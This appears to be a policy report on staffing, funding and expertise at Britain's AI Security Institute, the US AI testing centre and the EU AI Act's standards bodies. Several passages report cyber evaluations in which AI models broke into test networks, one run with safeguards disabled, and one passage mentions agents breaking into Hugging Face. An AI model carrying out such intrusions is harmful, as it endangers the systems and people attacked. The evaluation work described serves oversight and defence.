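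GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is strong evidence of what the model can do, but not strong evidence that members of the public could use it to break into a well-defended company.

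Few governments could have run this test, because it takes specialists to build a secure network and then work out how a model got through it. AISI will keep needing these specialists. The test, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and the best models passed it at the first attempt. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to challenge models for much longer, and the staff will now have to build a harder one.

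### Fair competition

Open competition exists to stop officials from giving public jobs to their friends, and AISI recruits from a small field in which many people know one another. Exceptions to open competition could favour candidates with contacts over equally good ones without them. The field also has close financial ties to the companies that AISI tests. AISI's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI.

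The Commission replies that it relaxed the method of recruitment but kept the standards. Repeated technical interviews are a reasonable safeguard against hiring someone incompetent, but they do less to help qualified people who never heard about the job.

It is hard to judge how often this happens. The Commission is a regulator describing its own scheme, and it quotes praise from AISI's then chief technology officer. It does not state how many people AISI appointed by exception, how long those appointments took or how many went to people whom AISI staff already knew. Publication does not fill the gap, because its threshold of Pay Band 2 probably excludes nearly all researchers, whose base salaries in the table are considerably lower than directors' pay.

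A yearly count of exceptions at every grade would take little work and would not identify anyone. Without that count, the scheme looks defensible for a few urgent specialist posts, but less so as the Commission extends it to more of government.

### Whether people stay

AISI does not publish a turnover rate, and the known figures are consistent with very different rates. It could have reached 100 technical staff by hiring 20 people and losing 10, or by hiring 60 and losing 50.

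The idea of a tour of duty suggests that many people do not plan to stay long, and appointments by exception are for a fixed period. If technical staff stayed two years on average, a team of 100 would have to hire about 50 people a year to remain the same size, or about 25 if they stayed four years. Class Approvals make it easier to replace staff who leave, but newcomers still need experienced colleagues to train them.

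In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's website listed Adam Beaumont as interim director, Jade Leung as chief technology officer, Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Chris Summerfield as research director. At least three of the four have since left those posts. De Zoete was director by September and now shares the leadership with Nate Burnikell, as their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) shows. The institute's careers page describes Irving as a former chief scientist, and in October the institute was inviting expressions of interest in the research director's job.

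These departures are less alarming than they look in a list. Beaumont was only an interim director. Leung gave up her full-time posts for personal reasons and remains involved as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). But Leung helped build AISI's research programme, and as a part-time vice-chair she cannot supervise junior researchers every day. Irving had come from Google DeepMind. AISI may find it harder to replace people with their experience than to recruit ten more engineers.

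### Borrowing from the rest of government

A new public body can solve its own shortage of experts by hiring from other public bodies and leaving them short. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. AISI's policy, operations and strategy teams include people from the prime minister's office and the national security community. At least two people also moved to AISI from the EU's AI Office in 2025.

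AISI's hiring of technical staff probably has little effect on the rest of government. The business case for Class Approvals rested on the claim that these staff had skills unavailable elsewhere in government, and the best-known researchers came from AI companies and universities. Hiring policy staff may have a larger effect, because the nationality rules limit AISI to much the same candidates as other departments.

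AISI also helps spread knowledge of AI among civil servants. Two of its staff developed training that has reached more than 400 of them, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. A short course won't turn an official into an evaluator, but it could help officials understand an evaluator's report. One of the two staff members has since left government for an organisation that trains AI safety researchers.

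Some signs suggest that AISI's staff are stretched. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting, and had then proposed a date when members were away. The chair's letter, Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, gives no reason for the delay, so the cause may instead be poor administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the technical staff AISI's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them with tasks such as funding research or leading the use of AI in public services. Yet ministers keep adding work. AISI is to help shape technical standards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and is already helping to plan the response to incidents involving AI agents.

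### Expertise without legal powers

Developers give AISI their models voluntarily, which has worked well at times. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings within six days. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. Davies says companies respond by fixing the problems and "strengthen their system with us".

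The limits of recruiting experts became clear in September 2026. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Politico then reported that the White House had asked the labs to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, and the government confirmed on 12 October that it was testing the latest generation. AISI had over a hundred technical experts throughout, and hiring more would not have restored access any sooner.

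Even with access to companies' leading models, AISI's staff do not receive information about how those models are trained. They can measure how well a model hacks, but they cannot easily check a company's account of how the model acquired that ability. AISI has made the government less dependent on companies for technical judgement, but it still depends on them for the models and much of the background information.

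In the October speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for hiring experts, but the inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills, and the institute has no similar right of access to AI companies.

Defenders of the voluntary system usually argue that companies share more with a partner than with a regulator who might punish them. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that close collaboration helped both sides exchange information and that AISI's tests had found many vulnerabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This cooperative relationship may also help AISI recruit, because some researchers would rather study models than build legal cases.

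Critics answer that cooperation is least reliable when it matters most. Ritchie wants the government to keep Labour's 2024 promise of "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models (*Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The government has since promised to consider stronger rules, including ways to identify and report serious incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

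The critics have the better argument on access, although a new law would probably help less than they hope. Parliament could require a company to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but it would struggle to obtain an unreleased model from servers in California if the White House objected. The law would be most useful against a company that simply preferred not to cooperate.

AISI has influence inside government. It warned in late November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the warning alongside the prime minister's call for a G20 agreement in 2027. AISI may not have prompted that call, but few governments have advisers who can test safety claims themselves.

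### Which constraints Britain removed

Britain changed so many things at once that it is difficult to say which mattered most. Class Approvals cannot explain all of AISI's growth, because the pilot began in 2024 and the taskforce was already recruiting in 2023. The initial £100 million and the prime minister's personal backing came first, and they gave AISI funded posts and made the work attractive. The exceptions then helped it fill specialist posts quickly.

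Britain has removed slow hiring rules more completely than any other constraint, at least for technical staff. Pay is still a constraint, but the allowance lets AISI recruit people who could earn far more elsewhere. The nationality rules let AISI recruit specialists from around the world, though vetting keeps recent arrivals out of some posts. These rules do not increase the number of specialists worldwide, and AISI has hired some of its staff away from other public bodies, as it did with the two recruits from Brussels.

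Three prime ministers from two parties have supported AISI, and the latest increased its funding, but its legal mandate is weak and its access to models still depends on companies and the US government. Senior staff are now the hardest part of its recruitment to secure. Money and flexible rules helped AISI hire its first leaders quickly, but it now has to replace several of them within a few months.

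## Money, leadership and staffing at the US AI testing centre

AISI recruited with plenty of money and the support of three prime ministers. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has had much less money and political support. CAISSI is a research unit in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It has offices in Washington and San Francisco, close to the leading AI companies. In November 2026 it still had no permanent director.

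The centre has had three names. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The current name follows an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*.

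The 2025 change moved the centre towards national security and foreign competition, but the latest one affected only the wording. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, staff test American and foreign models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, and help companies write voluntary standards. In March, NIST (2026) told its outside advisers that the centre's staff also chair a taskforce of specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy and other agencies.

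Like AISI, CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements give its staff access to models before release and waive the terms of service so that staff can attack the models' safeguards.

### Seventeen assignments on $10 million

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre seventeen assignments, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. They range from the science of measuring AI to the analysis of global competition. Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). That is about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026).

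Split equally, $10 million comes to about $590,000 per assignment. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the centre to have more money, estimates the full cost of a technical specialist at about $350,000 a year. Each assignment would therefore get fewer than two people, even if the centre spent nothing on computing. The centre actually had about $15 million available in fiscal 2026, because a federal technology fund had lent it $10 million to spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan does not cover anything after fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September.

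IFP estimated the cost of the assignments by working out the staff, computing and contracts they would require, and comparing the results with staffing at bodies such as AISI. A minimal centre costing $26 million a year could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but would have to drop many of the lesser assignments. Carrying out every assignment would cost $84 million. The estimate is a reasonable but imprecise guide to the size of the gap. IFP assumes that everyone earns the top salary on the ordinary federal scale, which is too much for administrators and too little for senior researchers.

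Politicians from both parties agree that the centre needs more resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said evaluators could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wanted the centre to be able to recruit them for "tours of duty", a phrase some AISI staff also use. The White House had already asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027.

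Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law with $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the amendment.

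OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company has an interest in this, since a capable voluntary tester could make binding rules look less necessary, but its request is consistent with what the centre's other supporters want. This agreement had produced little by early November, when the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. Even if Obernolte's bill passes, Congress will normally have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

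The administration could also find money for the centre without Congress. According to IFP, NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and the agency's leaders have considerable freedom over roughly 70% of that. Raising the centre's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of the flexible part.

Other parts of NIST would have to pay for this, and they are already short of people. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that the agency lost more than 700 positions after Trump returned to office in 2025. Its Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left. Among other work, the laboratory checks the encryption in products the government buys, and a sample of 30 recent checks took an average of 348 days each. The staff have shortened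 the queue, but the programme's manager said they would be "a lot better off" without the losses. Taking more money from the laboratory could ease the AI testing centre's shortage of experts but worsen the laboratory's own.

### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became the centre's director in April 2026 and left within a week. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. Sources told The Washington Post that the administration pushed Burns out because he had worked there, according to the Ukrainian news report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, took over the same month.

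The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July, after three months in the job. An official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*. Almost 16 weeks later it had not named one, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was also acting head of CAISSI.

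The official's explanation may be true of Fall, but it does not explain the long vacancy. Burns's removal could have made the post harder to fill, because candidates from AI companies now have to consider whether they could lose the job over a political quarrel.

Meanwhile, other agencies received work that the centre might have expected to do. On 2 June Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software vulnerabilities, and did not name CAISI among the participants.

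The press also reported in June that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director on 26 June, asking them to let the centre publish as much as possible. In August, Congress began asking why the test reports had stopped.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, on 17 September. The Associated Press therefore went too far when it wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The centre has also continued to write guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, NIST invites comments on a draft about measuring how much AI improves people's performance.

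The centre seems to publish less about American models than it used to. All the assessments of individual models since June in NIST's list of the centre's news are of Chinese models. Those reports are useful, but the strongest models are American, and the public now learns less about what the government has found in them.

### A rough headcount

A reliable headcount is hard to find. NIST describes the centre's six teams as small, and ABC News calls the whole centre "tiny" and mentions departures, but neither gives a number.

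IFP's cost model gives a rough estimate of how many staff each budget would support. It adds 10% to staff costs for overheads, then another 18% for computing, contractors and grants, so each dollar of staff costs requires a budget of about $1.30. The estimates below assume $350,000 a person.

| Annual budget | Approximate staff |
|---|---|
| $10 million, the regular allocation | 22 |
| $15 million, with the loan | 33 |
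| $20 million, in Obernolte's bill | 44 |
| $27 million, in the White House request | 59 |
| $84 million, to carry out every assignment | 185 |
| $100 million, Obernolte's suggestion | 220 |

The true number of staff could be higher, because junior staff cost less and other employers may lend people to the centre. It probably has a few dozen staff, compared with about 250 at AISI in August 2025.

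With 22 to 33 people, the six teams would have about four to six members each. If one person resigned, a team could lose the only member who knows how to test a particular kind of biological model. The unspecified "departures" may therefore matter even if there were only a few.

### Six teams without vacancies

The centre's careers page, which NIST last updated on 30 September 2026, lists all six teams as not hiring. The teams cover agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships.

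A shortage of candidates would normally leave posts open, but CAISI's teams have no vacancies. The teams also recruit from different professions, and the US is unlikely to have run short of biosecurity experts, hackers and standards specialists at the same time. The cause is more likely to be inside the government, such as a lack of funded posts, doubts about the next budget or a decision to wait for a new director.

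The date on the page does not show when hiring stopped, because NIST probably edited the text on 30 September to replace "AI" with "SI", the day after Trump signed the renaming order. In early March the centre was still inviting AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). In an earlier notice, *Apply on USAJobs*, NIST sought a research scientist for the applied systems team, which now has no vacancies. The team still offers one small route in, through a National Academies research associateship programme.

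Good candidates may still be scarce even though the centre has stopped hiring. In March NIST asked its advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster, which suggests that it had some difficulty while hiring was open. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the US Tech Force, a federal scheme for technologists, in its first month, but probably few of them could design a test of whether an AI model gives help with biological weapons. No one can tell how many suitable people would apply to the centre until it reopens hiring.

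### Federal pay

Pay will matter again if hiring resumes. The top salary on the ordinary federal scale was $195,200 in 2025, while median pay for software engineers in the AI industry was over $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute. Agencies can add a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% if the government's personnel office approves, but total pay normally cannot exceed $250,600.

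An evaluator on the top ordinary salary could receive $244,000 with a 25% bonus. A 50% bonus would bring the total to $292,800, but the evaluator would lose $42,200 of it to the pay limit. The personnel office can allow higher pay for critical posts. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which could cost some of them more than the lower salary.

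These limits do not explain why the American centre is so much smaller than the British one. AISI's top technical salary is almost exactly the American limit before bonuses, but AISI has managed to recruit. An engineer in San Francisco probably gives up more pay by joining the government than one in London, however. US agencies also have permission until 2028 to hire for technical AI jobs without most of the usual procedures, much as AISI can under its exceptions.

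A clearer difference is that CAISSI employs only US citizens. It cannot hire the foreign engineers who are eligible for AISI's technical posts.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the three would report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

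Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy in this area, since AI could greatly improve or greatly worsen people's lives. Supporters of the closer link think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

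The supporters have a point. The centre was losing work to the NSA and other agencies, and Kratsios, who would gain more control over it, has publicly supported a bigger budget. Even a fully independent testing centre has no effect if officials ignore its results.

The evidence so far favours the critics. The reported order to stop publishing came after Lutnick invited the two White House officials to help run the centre, and the extra money had not arrived by November. The centre may have gained influence in private, which outsiders would struggle to see. Publishing test methods and results would be the best protection against political interference, because independent researchers could repeat the tests and spot problems.

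The move would also take three officials from a staff of 30, and these three are probably among the people best able to train newcomers.

### Partners abroad

The centre's joint test with AISI in July is an example of what foreign partners could lose. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, after which anyone with enough computing power could run it. The two institutes published their results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

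Governments therefore had a measure of the model's abilities before the planned release of its weights. The testers called the assessment preliminary and used only a small set of tests, so the next one could be even narrower if either side loses staff.

This cooperation between the US and UK goes back to a 2024 agreement in which they promised joint testing and said they would explore staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. Countries without a strong institute of their own depend more on what the British and Americans publish, so they lose most when CAISI publishes little about American models.

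A weaker centre could also delay its partners' work. If the White House again asks AI companies to keep new models from Britain's AISI until US agencies have reviewed them, as it reportedly did in September, a slow US review will hold up the British one. CAISI has a role in the administration's pre-release testing, so its staff shortage could slow the US review, though the NSA and other agencies may do much of the testing.

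Other countries are already working together without relying entirely on Washington. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a test of AI agents by members of an international network of institutes. The US government co-hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco, but the United States is not among the nine participants listed, which include Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission. The list may be incomplete. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the UK would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

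These countries can develop tests together, but they cannot easily replace an American government body that has its own agreements with the labs. Still, they would not welcome everything a stronger CAISI did, because its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. European officials might get better test results from a larger American centre, but also face more of its staff in standards negotiations.

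### Why the centre is short of staff

The weak mandate is the most serious of the five constraints. No law establishes the centre, so Lutnick was able to rename and redirect it in 2025, and a later secretary could do the same. Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to abolish or neglect, but it probably would not stop the White House from choosing the centre's leaders or influencing what they publish.

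The shortage of funded posts is a close second among the constraints on staffing. The regular budget would pay for about an eighth of the staff needed to carry out every assignment, and even the White House's request would pay for only about a third. Once hiring resumed, pay and the citizenship rule would reduce the number of candidates, probably most of all for senior and highly specialised jobs. It is impossible to judge whether there are enough qualified Americans for the ordinary posts while every team is closed to applicants.

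With more money, the centre would soon have too few supervisors for its new staff. If Congress provided $84 million next year, the centre, which has 33 staff, would have to hire about 150 more, or four to five for each current employee. It would have even fewer people to supervise them if three of its senior officials had moved to the White House by then.

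## Standards committees and national authorities under the EU AI Act

Much of the EU's AI Act depends on people outside the AI Office, AISI and the American testing centre. Private committees write the technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply, and each of the 27 member states must name and staff its own supervisory authorities. These committees and authorities deal mainly with high-risk AI, the Act's category for systems that could seriously damage people's health, safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards are well behind schedule.

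### From a legal duty to a standard

The Act requires providers to reduce the risks of a high-risk system to an acceptable level, but it does not say what level is acceptable. The Commission has asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out details like this in standards. Their members are the national standards organisations of 34 European countries. In 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose five working groups draft the standards.

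A working group negotiates each text until its members broadly agree, and Commission officials comment on it. National standards bodies then hold a public enquiry, in which they collect comments and vote. A draft passes only if enough countries, with enough of the population, support it. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally vote again before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

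The Commission then checks whether the standard meets the Act's requirements. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow it gain a "presumption of conformity". This means authorities automatically treat them as complying with the part of the law that the standard covers, as the Commission told the EU's ombudsman in February 2026. Companies can comply in other ways, but Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, says this is more complex and costs more.

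### Missed deadlines

The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The final text of the Act appeared in July 2024, when more than half of that time had passed. The committee missed the deadline, and the Commission issued an updated request in June 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides by the committee's secretariat, gives the new deadline as August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives August 2025, which is probably a mistake because it would have allowed only two months.

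By autumn 2025 CEN and CENELEC were taking emergency measures. They stopped registering new AI projects outside the Commission's request, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee. They also asked for a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports. If a draft passed its public enquiry, they could now publish it without the second vote. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

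The first draft to reach this stage failed. It covered quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law. When the enquiry closed in January 2026, the draft had received 1,288 comments and had too little support, both by number of countries and by population (ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026)). The committee revised it, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Parliament's researchers date the publication to October, when they counted it as the only finished standard of those the Commission had requested.

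The other standards were still in development. The cybersecurity draft went to public enquiry in May 2026, more than eight months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists a projected publication date of 12 January 2027. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, for which it relies on the Code of Practice.

### Postponing the high-risk rules

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 also moved the start of the high-risk rules.

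| High-risk systems | Old start date | New start date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring or credit-scoring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Omnibus gives the late standards as one reason for the change. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have standards and guidelines before the obligations began. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 went further, tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards.

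The delay in the standards did not force the EU to postpone the rules. The Commission could have written its own "common specifications" or filled the gaps with guidance, and Euronews reported in April 2025 that it might consider temporary alternatives. The Omnibus was also part of a wider effort to reduce the regulatory burden on business, and a response to slow progress in setting up national authorities. The missing standards probably made postponement much easier to justify, but some governments and companies would have wanted it anyway.

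The new dates leave companies little time. If the standards had arrived in April 2025, providers of stand-alone systems would have had about 15 months to apply them. A cybersecurity standard published in January 2027 would give them less than 11 months, and the Commission would still have to review it. The final law has fixed dates, so the rules will apply in December 2027 even if some standards are late again. Until then, people rejected by hiring software will have to rely on older laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

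### Why the standards are late

JTC 21 had 195 eligible participants in spring 2025, and Smith calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. But the secretariat's slides list the number of new members as one of the difficulties, because many of them had never drafted a standard.

Experienced drafters seem to have been scarce. An official on one national AI committee told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people followed the work and "maximum five" wrote the standards. This is an anonymous remark about one country, but the emergency measures also suggest a shortage. CEN and CENELEC would have had little reason to stop new projects, or to give six drafts to people who were already active, if they had plenty of capable drafters available.

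The workload is heavy. At a five-day meeting in London, participants considered requests to change the editor's replies to the 1,288 comments on quality management. Discussing every comment would have left less than two minutes for each, even at eight hours a day. Two other drafts, on bias and data, required a three-day workshop in Delft that January. Experts typically pay their own travel and hotel costs. A large company can easily cover these costs and treat the meetings as part of an employee's job, while an independent expert may have to give up paid work to attend.

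But much of the delay came from disagreement among people who already had the expertise. Some companies wanted to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management under the Act. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI and defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act regulates products and is concerned with risk to people. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), the argument held up work on quality management for more than a year, until the committee agreed to go through the international text line by line. The Commission eventually ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the Act's requirements.

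The quality management standard was nevertheless the first of the requested standards to be finished, so the others must have had serious problems too. One is that nobody has much experience with the subjects they are supposed to cover. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with things like the flammability of toys, and the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights. Smith writes that some areas have no established state of the art for a standard to record. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the original deadline, they found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. More engineers might have helped with the detail, but they have no special knowledge of how much bias is acceptable in hiring software.

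Standards are also often late in industries not known for a lack of experts. Revising a European cement standard has taken more than a decade, for example, and radio equipment manufacturers had to wait until 2025 for standards on some of their cybersecurity duties.

Scarce expertise therefore seems to have contributed to the delay, but less than the unrealistic timetable, disagreement and the newness of the subject. The shortage is mainly of people who understand AI, EU law and standards drafting, and have time to do the work. Recruiting a hundred more newcomers in 2025 might have slowed the committee down, because the experienced drafters would have had to train them. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately delaying the work to keep it at international level, but the group offers no proof.

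The emergency measures also have risks. When the committee skips the second vote, it defers comments from the enquiry to the next version of the standard, so companies could receive a text with known faults. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own for its January 2025 study. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others who appeared in colleagues' posts or in conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks and 13 (9%) from civil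 society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, although more than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies.

The method has weaknesses. The group could not confirm every membership, and people who advertise themselves on LinkedIn may not be typical of the committee. The European Commission said more than 200 experts were registered. But it did not dispute the overall picture at the time, and it accepted in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry supplied most participants.

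A year later, however, the Commission told the ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee, according to the committee's own survey. Of the 195 people eligible, 146 replied, and ETUC warns in its newsletter that the replies may not be representative. The two studies may also classify consultants differently. The corporate share in the campaigners' list falls from 55% to 38% without the consultancies, so both results could be roughly right if the survey counted self-employed consultants as independents.

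The disagreement about consultants matters because consultants do not have to say publicly who pays them. An expert with long experience of AI standards described a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points, as if there were a consensus, when "they all have the same line manager".

National delegations also have influence because they can vote. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three of these delegations, although heads of delegation have to follow the position agreed in their country. The four organisations that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment cannot vote. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year, which has to pay for their work on all kinds of standards.

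The Commission argues in its defence that companies have the necessary technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups because they would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. The Commission's argument is a good one for keeping companies on the committee. A standard on how AI systems should record their activity, for instance, would probably be worse without people who have built such systems. The argument is weaker where the committee has to decide how much risk the public should accept. The European Ombudsman similarly noted, when opening an inquiry into the process, that the standards involve broader discretionary choices as well as technical ones.

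The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that depending on companies' expertise is dangerous, but also that the EU can use it fairly safely if it has enough people of its own to check the results. One participant said that the international definition of risk would have let companies balance people's rights against profit. Commission officials understood the problem and rejected the standard. About a dozen officials carried out the February 2025 review. Five of the seven officials who observe the committee come from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit, which also has to enforce the Act.

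More openness would also help. Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. This would take little effort and would not remove anyone with useful knowledge. The Commission replied that disclosing the committee's working papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, but that is hardly a reason to conceal whom an expert works for. The ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has since at least partly sided with the campaigners, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

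### National authorities

Each member state needs market surveillance authorities to check AI systems on its territory. These authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out that an authority can use them only once its government has set it up. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that the Danish government had still not named a national supervisor. Danes therefore had no domestic route for complaints about the new rules, which include a duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

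A lack of experts probably does not explain why Denmark was late to name a supervisor, since its national standards body provides the secretary of JTC 21. Naming a supervisor is a political and legal decision, and a government can give the job to an existing agency without creating new posts. The number of countries that have named an authority is therefore a poor measure of how many can enforce the Act.

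Article 70 of the Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and the relevant standards. Governments must also report to the Commission every two years on the authorities' funding and staff. Comparing vacancies with funded posts in those reports would help to show whether a country lacks qualified people or has not funded the posts to hire them.

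National authorities will need technical staff partly because the Act allows most providers of high-risk systems to assess their own compliance. A national inspector may be the first outsider to examine many of these systems closely. The postponement gives governments another 16 months to recruit and train inspectors, but they can use that time only if they fund the posts before the rules apply.

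### Sharing experts

Not every country needs a full set of specialists. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. Central supervision could prevent a lot of duplicated work. If all 27 countries each hired three people to examine the same few companies' chatbots, they would need 81 specialists, more than the AI Office has in its two enforcement units. A central team of 15 might do the same work, though the AI Office would have to recruit them.

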